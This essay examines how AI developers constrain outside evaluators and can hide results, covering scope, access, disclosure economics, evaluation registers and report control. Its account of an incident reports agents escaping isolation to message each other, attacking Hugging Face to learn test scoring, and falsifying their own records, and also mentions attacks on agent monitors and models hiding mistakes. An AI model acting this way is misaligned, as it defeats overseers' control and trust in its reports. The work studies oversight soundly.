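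Judging by the published record, developers do not appear to have punished METR for unwelcome findings. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. Since then, according to the list on its website, METR has published three more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide reports that METR took no payment for that evaluation.

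That is evidence against the idea that one critical report ends a relationship, but it comes from an easy case. A company can fix a weakness in its monitoring and be glad that METR found it before an attacker did. It would gain much less from a report that its executives had broken a safety promise, and nothing on METR's list shows how Anthropic would respond to one. METR's account also suggests that a developer can get a gentler report without threatening anyone. METR says it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it relied on good relationships, and it mentions no threat from any company.

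METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what evaluators and the public should learn. An obvious first step would be to end companies' option to withdraw without the public knowing. If the same four companies took part under that rule, their participation would be stronger evidence of their willingness to accept bad news than it was in the spring.

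## Who decides what the evaluator may examine

A developer can keep a finding out of an evaluation report by limiting the scope of the evaluation so that the evaluator never comes across it. The developer can do this without withdrawing from the evaluation or editing the report.

### What each limit hides

If a developer doesn't want an evaluator to notice that its model sometimes conceals its mistakes, the simplest approach is to ask the evaluator a narrow question. Suppose the contract covers only whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The evaluator can answer that well, and may catch the model concealing a mistake along the way, but it won't have time to find out how often this happens, and the contract may not let it report anything outside the question.

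The developer could also hand over an early or weakened version of the model. The evaluator can still find faults that this version shares with the final one, but not behaviors that emerged in later training. The evaluator will also struggle to tell whether the model lacks an ability or the developer has suppressed it.

METR tries to deal with this by asking developers to commit themselves in writing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the checklist it sent to Anthropic. Among other things, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it hadn't trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and that METR had every tool and setting known to bring out the model's best performance. A developer could still lie, but a false answer in writing is riskier for a company than silence.

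An evaluator who receives summaries instead of raw records can check whether the developer's numbers add up. Suppose the developer's monitoring system flagged 12 out of 10,000 conversations. The evaluator can ask what happened in those 12. But if the model conceals its mistakes well, most of them will be in the 9,988 conversations that the system passed, and the developer can't include them in a summary because its system didn't detect them.

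An evaluator with access to records but not to staff can look for contradictions between documents. It probably won't learn about a test that a team proposed and a manager rejected in conversation, or about a figure in the report that everyone on the team distrusts.

### How long evaluators get

When testing time is short, evaluators are most likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model conceals a mistake in one task out of 500, and an evaluator can check 50 tasks a day. In four days the evaluator checks 200 tasks and has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one case. In 20 days the evaluator checks 1,000 tasks, and the chance rises to about 86%. If the model concealed a mistake in one task out of ten, four days would be plenty of time to see a case.

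Short testing periods date back to at least April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers of its model o3 less than a week, compared with six months for a tester of GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation lets an evaluator check more tasks per day, but people still have to decide what to look for and work out what strange results mean.

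Pre-release testing can still be just as short, as SecureBio's four days with Astra showed. Work inside a company tends to last longer. Apollo's team has four months at OpenAI, and METR spent about ten weeks on its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report. The shortest periods seem to come just before a launch, when a bad result would hurt the developer most.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

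The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented example of how scope and access affect what evaluators find. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents should have been unable to communicate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

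On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate seven questions. Six of them resemble questions in a post METR had already published on what such an investigation might cover. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour.

It was sensible to ask how the test contributed to the attack. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be hacked in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But the agreement left out three topics from METR's post: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Readers can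 therefore learn from the report how a badly designed test contributed to the attack, but not how OpenAI's training did.

OpenAI also set the period under review, which officially ran from 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the records the researchers saw began on 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

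The end date is reasonable because Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, which is consistent with the researchers' own analysis. OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to a key internal system on 26 June. The researchers couldn't check whether that was the first time, because the question was out of scope.

OpenAI disclosed the excluded events in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which covers both the message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. But the outside researchers didn't see that report before publication, and their agreement didn't cover verifying it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of anything outside the agreed scope.

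#### From two days to six

OpenAI extended the original visit because the researchers reported that their data was incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the researchers could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 280 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A better picture of how the agents reasoned, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
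| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who had written and read which messages, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own records |

Each transcript recorded what one agent did, including its raw chain of thought. OpenAI had put together the early sets by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The full archive of the main message board, with 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day of the first visit.

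On 3 August the researchers asked for a broader set of records, but said they would go ahead with what they had if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time.

During the second visit, the researchers measured the gaps in the transcripts by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages related to the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI traced six of the 15 with a more careful search, then repeated the check on around 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It offered a much larger set of transcripts and invited the researchers back.

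This check worked because the researchers had two records of the same events. A developer that selects the transcripts can leave out any of them, but the missing agents' messages will still be on the board. With only the 285 transcripts, the researchers could have suspected a gap but would have had no good way to measure it.

The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had succeeded in making the record show a different command or result from the real one. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, and every case was a small experiment that was easy to spot. Because of the missing records, a report based on the first two visits would have left out one of the investigation's main findings, even if OpenAI had removed nothing from it.

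None of this shows that OpenAI was trying to hide the falsified records. It was still investigating the attack itself, repeated the researchers' check, and told them how bad the gap was. By the end it had also provided about $400,000 of free computing and let the researchers speak to nine of its own researchers in some depth. A company trying to hide the records would probably have ended the investigation after the second visit. The researchers could then have told readers that records were missing, but not what was in them.

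#### What six days could not settle

The outside researchers could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The outside researchers could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't change the circumstances to see whether the agents would behave differently.

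They also had far more material than three people could read in six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that also ran the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its description of an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's software didn't make clear that the attempt was malicious.

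METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but admits that it might have missed a lie. The researchers had obtained access to the raw records but, short of time, they relied largely on summaries written by one of the developer's own models.

Some readers thought the terms were far too restrictive. In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one praised the researchers but denied that their report was independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite them next time. The same reader wanted access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes and decides for itself which parts of a flight recording to listen to.

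The researchers had a reason not to insist on such terms. METR says the worry about deterring other developers affected the drafting of the report, and the same worry gives an evaluator a reason to accept a narrow scope. A company asked for full access may refuse to give any, and other companies may then not approach the evaluator.

Even on these terms, three people working for six days found out a great deal that the public could otherwise have learned only from OpenAI. But a developer that has seen OpenAI get credit for openness with this much access has little reason to offer more.

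### When the evaluator has to trust the answers

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report had a different weakness, which was that many of the facts came from Anthropic's own answers to METR's questions. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. To check this, METR also had an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and some unpublished evidence.

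One of those answers was wrong. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, which may teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, posted on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's admission that it discovered "internal miscommunications" on the subject only through METR's questions. So a reviewer can uncover something that a developer's own leaders don't know. METR's review also led Anthropic to change some of its practices sooner. By METR's count, an earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues with the report and the final version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had fixed some in the meantime.

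But METR caught the error because Anthropic rechecked its answer. A dishonest developer could have repeated the first answer, and METR would have had little evidence to contradict it. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for successive models. Outside the review itself, METR's team acknowledged that it had taken many claims on good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. This is a serious limitation because a developer that suppresses findings is not acting in good faith.

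#### Private interviews

METR tried one check that doesn't depend on the company's good faith. It asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact the volunteers and other employees privately for one-to-one interviews. If an employee's account had contradicted the company's answers, METR would have known what to investigate further.

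METR interviewed only one employee and found no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak evidence that the answers were true. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was false and would admit it to an evaluator, interviewing one randomly chosen staff member would have a 10% chance of exposing the false answer, and interviewing ten would have about a 65% chance.

Interviewing more people also protects those who talk. If METR speaks to one person and then asks an awkward question about training data, the company may guess where the question came from, which is much harder if METR has spoken to 20 people. It also helps protect interviewees if evaluators choose whom to approach, and if managers neither sit in nor receive a list of names afterwards.

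METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the sabotage report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the sabotage report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage. The lack of such reports is reassuring only if employees would have felt safe making them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on.

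Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). According to KJZZ, Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

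Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI says it fired all three for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns about safety. Its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the three had described, according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They didn't specify the breach and said a public back-and-forth would not be productive. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also didn't claim to have told the three what the breach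 was.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its investigators named Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the Hugging Face team, as a suspect. They asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

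Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any outside the company. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal for such conversations but that the use of the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

There was also a dispute over policy. Balesni and others had proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read, and Balesni had discussed the idea with a board member. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access to investigate the attack. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, had wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

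Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks about the design of its models, and disappearing messages make it hard for an employee to prove his innocence. But OpenAI has published no evidence of a specific leak by any of the three. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it.

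Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but until OpenAI explains what he did wrong, his former colleagues can't know which conversations are safe.

Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, where Greenblatt now works. So far the formal relationship has survived, and OpenAI included METR among the assessors it named in November. But OpenAI's terms for Apollo leave evaluators little room for informal conversations with staff.

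Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff can deal with auditors. Such rules would also help OpenAI, which could then name the rule an employee had broken. Anthropic, which gives METR employee-like access, has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. Its employees at least know roughly what they may share, though the exception for model design would also cover a fault caused by that design.

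### Legal protection for people who talk

Some employees will want legal protection as well as a company rule, because the company can change its rules. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected staff whose job at a leading AI developer is to deal with serious safety risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company.

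Outside evaluators are not on that list. An employee who tells METR about the same danger would have to find protection elsewhere. A model that conceals its mistakes from ordinary users would probably not count as a catastrophic danger in any case. An obvious change would be to protect reports to accredited evaluators in the same way as reports to the attorney general, provided the evaluators can keep secrets. Evaluators would then hear about problems that nobody thought to include in the contract.

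Even under a better law, retaliation would be hard to prove. A company rarely admits that it fired someone for speaking up. It cites a security rule or a breach of trust, and the employee has to show that her report played a part in the firing. That is much harder if the company gives its reasons only verbally, as Korbak says OpenAI did.

Researchers working without a developer's invitation need a different kind of protection. No agreed scope limits what they can examine in a model sold to the public, but developers' terms of service often forbid the tests they want to run, and a developer can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. Supporters of a "safe harbour" therefore want developers to promise not to take either step against anyone who tests in good faith, avoids harming users and reports dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. A promise that covered only lawsuits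 would be of limited use, since a researcher without an account can't test the model.

Developers fairly object that a criminal trying to get hacking instructions out of a model can claim to be a researcher. Registering researchers in advance would solve much of this problem, but someone other than the developer would need to keep the register. Otherwise the developer would again be choosing its own evaluators.

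A safe harbour would work well for a model that conceals mistakes from its customers, because an outsider can catch it doing so with an ordinary account. A safe harbour would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI had no plans to sell it.

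## Whether a developer can keep whole results out of sight

OpenAI was outsiders' only source of information about the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Developers are likewise the only source of information about many of the tests they run on their own models. If a test goes badly, the developer can leave it out of the system card, and readers who have never heard of the test won't notice the omission.

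Economists have studied what a sensible reader should infer from a missing result. Much depends on whether the reader knows the developer ran the test.

### What readers can infer from silence

Suppose 100 developers each test how often their model reports its own mistakes. A model scores 1 if it reports all of them and 0 if it reports none, and the 100 scores are spread evenly between the two. Everyone knows that all 100 developers ran the test. A developer can keep its score secret, but it can't publish a false one.

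If no developer published, readers would assume that each model had the average score of 0.5, so every developer with a better score would want to publish it. Once those 50 had published, readers would know that the remaining scores averaged 0.25, and developers that had scored above 0.25 would publish too. The average of the unpublished scores would keep falling until nearly every developer had published, and readers could assume that any remaining developer had close to the worst score.

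Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. It can happen without honest developers or a law that compels publication. But according to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), it requires that disclosure is free, that readers know the sender has the information, and that they are sceptical when the sender stays silent.

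Publishing a result usually harms an AI developer in some way, because the result can reveal something useful to rivals. Suppose this harm is as bad for the developer as losing 0.1 points. The developer will then publish only if its score is at least 0.1 higher than readers would otherwise assume. Scores below 0.2 stay secret, because readers assume that silent developers average 0.1, so a developer that scored 0.2 would gain exactly as much as it lost by publishing.

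### When readers don't know about the test

Ronald Dye pointed out a more serious problem in 1985. If readers don't know whether a developer ran the test, a developer with a bad score can pass for one with no score. A developer that didn't run the test can't prove that it didn't. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes it as a common theme of later research that unravelling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none.

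Suppose now that each developer ran the test with probability *p*. Readers know *p*, but not which developers ran the test. Those that did will withhold any score below some cutoff, *t*, which takes five steps to find:

1. A share 1 − *p* of developers never ran the test. Their models would have scored 1/2 on average.
2. A share *pt* ran the test and scored below *t*. Their scores average *t*/2.
3. The average for the whole silent group is therefore ((1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2) / ((1 − *p*) + *pt*). Readers will assume that any silent developer has this score.
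4. A developer that scored exactly *t* does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal *t*.
5. Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0. The positive solution is *t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

| Chance that a developer ran the test | Cutoff below which it withholds the score | Silent developers out of 100 | Of these, how many have a score to hide |
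|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 | 9 |

In the top row, 50 developers never ran the test, and their models would have averaged 0.5. Another 21 are hiding scores that average 0.21. The average for all 71 is 0.41, which is the cutoff.

The cutoff also shows how much the developer with the worst score gains by staying silent. Its model scored 0, but readers treat it as if it had scored 0.41, 0.24 or 0.09, depending on how sure they are that the developer ran the test. Readers who are nearly sure aren't badly misled, although they still don't see the result.

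The number of hidden scores is almost the same in the top two rows. When more developers run the test, each hides a smaller range of scores, but more of them have a score to hide. Even when readers are 99% sure that any given developer ran the test, about 9 in 100 developers hide a score. For that to fall to 1 in 100, readers would have to be 99.99% sure. A public announcement before the test can make them that sure, unlike a reputation for thorough testing.

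Announcing tests beforehand therefore matters about as much as a right to publish. Even an evaluator with an unconditional right to publish can lose its access partway through, and if nobody knew about the evaluation, nobody will ask why it ended. Telling the public about a test in advance also makes it harder for the developer to keep quiet about the result, and an evaluator can do this without a right to publish. Developers' own tests make up about two-thirds of those in system cards, and announcements could cover these too, whereas an outside evaluator's right to publish doesn't apply to most of them.

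METR's pilot with four companies in early 2026 created the uncertainty that Dye described. METR let companies leave without the public knowing, so readers can't tell whether a company missing from the report never joined or left after reading METR's findings. If METR had named the participants on the first day, any company that left would have had to explain why. A company could still have refused to join, but only before it knew what METR would find.

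OpenAI did better here when it named its four assessors in November, because people will notice if one of them never reports. But the public still won't know about every test the assessors run, so a report could appear on time and leave out a single bad result.

The calculation also assumes that readers consider why a result is missing. Readers who don't will assume a score of 0.5 for any developer that doesn't report one, so a developer with such readers would hide any score below 0.5.

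Real readers of system cards have some excuse for not being suspicious when a developer leaves a subject out, because so many developers do this that a reader can't conclude much about any one of them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models. Developers wrote little about social effects such as bias and environmental impact, and their reporting on those two subjects was declining. In interviews, developers indicated that they give such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures help people adopt the product or satisfy a rule.

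Legislators could penalise developers for withholding results, but some penalties may backfire. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a 2017 paper in which Dye found that if sellers must pay buyers larger damages for withholding information, they may disclose less. Buyers who expect compensation worry less when a seller withholds information, so the seller loses less by withholding it. A fine paid to the state shouldn't have this effect, because the buyers don't get the money.

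In a later model by Schantl and Wagenhofer that includes damage to a seller's reputation, sellers disclose their good results and their very worst ones, and hide those in between. That would be reassuring for AI safety, where the worst results matter most, but it happens only if the seller has enough reputation to lose.

### Publishing the best of several results

A developer with many results can publish the best one and withhold the rest. Readers who know about the test will still be misled if they don't know how many times the developer ran it.

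The best-documented case in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores and ranks the models, and developers advertise high ranks.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected samples of these contests between January and March 2025. They found that some developers tested several unreleased model variants at once under anonymous labels and did not have to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images.

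Suppose a developer's 27 variants are all equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, any one score has about a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations too high. With 27 scores, the chance that at least one is that much too high is nearly half (1 − 0.977²⁷). On average, the highest of the 27 is about two standard deviations too high. The developer can publish that score without falsifying anything, even though the variant is no better than the other 26.

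Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high.

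Their simulation-based estimates of the effect are less reliable. In one place they put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, and in another at about 50 points for 20. Several of the authors disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

#### Arena's reply and its later policy

Arena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to its site. It estimated that a developer that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as visitors vote on the released model. It also said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Singh and colleagues had found no academic laboratories using it.

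Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise. That is true, but the complaint was that a developer can publish whichever score came out higher by chance. Arena's point about fresh votes is much stronger. If the first 3,000 votes made a score 11 points too high, another 3,000 should cut the error roughly in half. Arena is also right that testing several variants helps a developer release a better model when the variants really differ.

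Fresh votes are a remedy only if visitors vote on the model the public can use. Meta's Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that it was updating its policies and that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised.

The current policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, treats public and unreleased models differently. Arena announces when it starts testing a public model, won't stop the test and publishes the score. Developers can still test multiple unreleased variants, subject to capacity. They can withdraw any of them, and they receive the results privately. When a developer releases a model tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

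Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on how many variants a developer can test at once. The April policy does neither. Over time it should correct the winning variant's score, but readers still won't learn how many variants lost.

Safety tests usually lack even that correction, because the public doesn't keep repeating them after release. Suppose a model conceals a mistake in 5% of tasks, and its developer runs a 200-task test ten times. The developer will find about 10 cases in a typical run, but on average only between 5 and 6 in the lowest of the ten. If the developer publishes only that lowest run, the model will appear to conceal mistakes about half as often as it does.

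### Evidence from drug trials

Drug companies also have reasons to publish their successes and leave out their failures. In the United States, a company that wants approval for a drug must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial plans in advance and later report the results, good or bad. Researchers can compare the FDA's files with the medical journals to see which trials are missing and how often failures go unpublished.

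*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compares the FDA's data on 74 trials of 12 drugs with what journals published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 3 appeared as negative or doubtful, 11 appeared in a form that made them look successful, and companies or journals left 22 unpublished. A doctor who relied on the journals would have found 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA found 38 in 74 (51%). The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

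Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Journals play a much smaller part in AI, where a developer writes and publishes its own system card, so a missing result is more likely to be the developer's choice.

In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 law required researchers to register many trials and post basic results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) then repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported about one in ten of the older negative trials and 7 of the 15 newer ones. They also exaggerated the newer drugs' effect half as much.

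Registration probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity were also putting pressure on antidepressant makers in the same years. Some selective reporting continued. Six of the 15 negative trials remained unpublished, and another two appeared only in a joint paper, where pooling their data and handling dropouts differently produced a positive result.

#### Choosing the outcome afterwards

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

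A registered trial has to name its main outcome in advance. Without that rule, researchers can measure many outcomes and lead with whichever looks best. If a drug does nothing and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Among the 25 registered trials, 12 found a benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to lead with those measures, their success rate might have been close to the earlier one.

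Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change. Registration began around 2000 for all the trials in their sample, so they can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed then. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the government institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin also chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them. Their results therefore concern the choice of outcomes within a trial and provide little evidence about trials that are never published.

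*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* avoids the problem of comparing different decades. It found favourable main results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%), but in only 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). The unregistered group is small, and researchers who don't register may differ in other ways from those who do, but the result is consistent with Kaplan and Irvin's explanation.

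Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that anyone will see its results. The American government's register, ClinicalTrials.gov, added a results database in 2007, but only 36% of that year's completed trials had results posted there, according to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*. Turner and colleagues report that authorities had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. Even so, outsiders can use the register to see which results are missing, while readers of a system card have no such list.

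### What a register of AI evaluations would need

A register of AI evaluations would have to record each test before anyone ran it. Each entry would name the model version and, as in a drug trial's registration, the question and the main measure. It would also state how many variants and runs the developer planned, because Arena's experience shows how much a developer can gain by choosing among them. Each entry would eventually need a result or a reason for abandoning the test.

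Some plans, such as detailed tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, would have to stay secret. Developers could deposit those plans with a trusted body, and the register would show only that each entry existed. If the register listed twelve sealed plans from a developer that reported nine results, readers would know to ask about the other three.

Safety researchers also need room to explore. METR's open brief at OpenAI is valuable because nobody has fixed all of its questions in advance. For such work, a register could list the evaluator, the model and the dates, and mark any exploratory findings as unplanned.

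The hardest part would be getting developers to register every test. A drug company can't easily run a secret trial, because it needs hundreds of patients and their doctors, but an AI developer can run many tests in an afternoon without anyone outside knowing. It could try a test privately and register it only if it liked the result, which readers would then trust more than they should.

Outside evaluators could prevent some of this by using questions that the developer hasn't seen. An auditor could also compare the register with the developer's computing records. But developers would still need a reason to take part. Drug companies send the FDA their trial plans because they can't get approval otherwise, but no regulator yet refuses to count unregistered AI tests.

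Researchers have built several pieces of such a system:

- Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, offer a step-by-step procedure in which evaluators register their plan before testing and explain any later changes. They complain that recent system cards reveal very little about whether developers ran other tests and left them out. Their procedure could supply the entries for a register, but it isn't one itself.
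- Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public catalogue of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. It includes only results that someone has reported, and leaves advance plans to other systems. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to check it against.
- Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes a list of tests that use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Since May 2026 contributors have added tests by linking to their code. The list tells people which tests exist, but not who plans to run them.

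None of these would show that a developer had run a test and withheld the result. There does not seem to be a public register yet that would do so for AI, as ClinicalTrials.gov does for medicine. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposed a simpler rule, requiring developers that register a model to share the nature and results of any evaluations they had run. This would make it riskier to leave out a bad result, but regulators would still depend on the developer to say which tests it had run.

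AI researchers haven't had much pressure to register their plans either. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that the journals and conferences that publish AI research did not require registration, and recommends that they do. It also notes that researchers in other fields say registration can make projects longer and more stressful.

At least one research team has shown that outsiders can register tests of AI models in advance. On 25 March 2026 it filed a plan on AsPredicted, a website for research plans, to test future models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The plan set out which models would qualify. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how the team then tested six that came out later. The team couldn't have tried the tests privately first, because the companies hadn't released the models. A developer could have tried them on its own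 model before release, so a register would be more convincing if outsiders ran the tests.

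## Who controls the text of a published report

If developers and evaluators had to register their tests, readers would at least know when a result was due. But a developer could still change the evaluator's report, because contracts often give developers some power over it.

These powers vary widely. An evaluator might write, "An unreleased model hid its mistakes in 5% of tasks, twice the rate before a change in its training." A developer with a publication veto can keep the whole report, including that sentence, from the public.

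A developer with the right to approve every non-public fact must still allow a report to be published, but it can remove most of the detail from this sentence. The model's existence, the 5% and the change in training are all non-public, so the evaluator might be left with "we have some concerns about honesty".

If the contract limits redactions to agreed categories, such as training methods, the developer can cut only the end of the sentence, and readers still learn that an unreleased model hid its mistakes in 5% of tasks. How much the developer can remove then depends on how broad the categories are and who decides whether a passage belongs in one.

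A developer that can only comment on a draft has to persuade the evaluator to change it. For example, the developer might point out that the tasks were unusually hard, and the evaluator might add a line about that or leave the text unchanged.

One agreement can combine several of these powers. Last spring, METR showed four companies a draft of its joint report as a courtesy, but each company had already decided which of its own secrets the report could contain.

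### Betty Dong's thyroid study

Medicine has a famous example of a sponsor's veto over publication. In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, the leading drug for an underactive thyroid, paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three rival versions. The company expected the study to show that Synthroid was better. The contract barred Dong from publishing her data without the company's written consent.

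By the end of 1990 Dong had found that the four drugs were interchangeable for most patients. The company, by then part of Boots, spent years attacking her methods. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) still accepted her paper and scheduled it for January 1995. The company threatened to sue, the university told Dong and her co-authors that it would not defend them, and they withdrew the paper shortly before publication. Company staff then published their own analysis of her data and reached the opposite conclusion.

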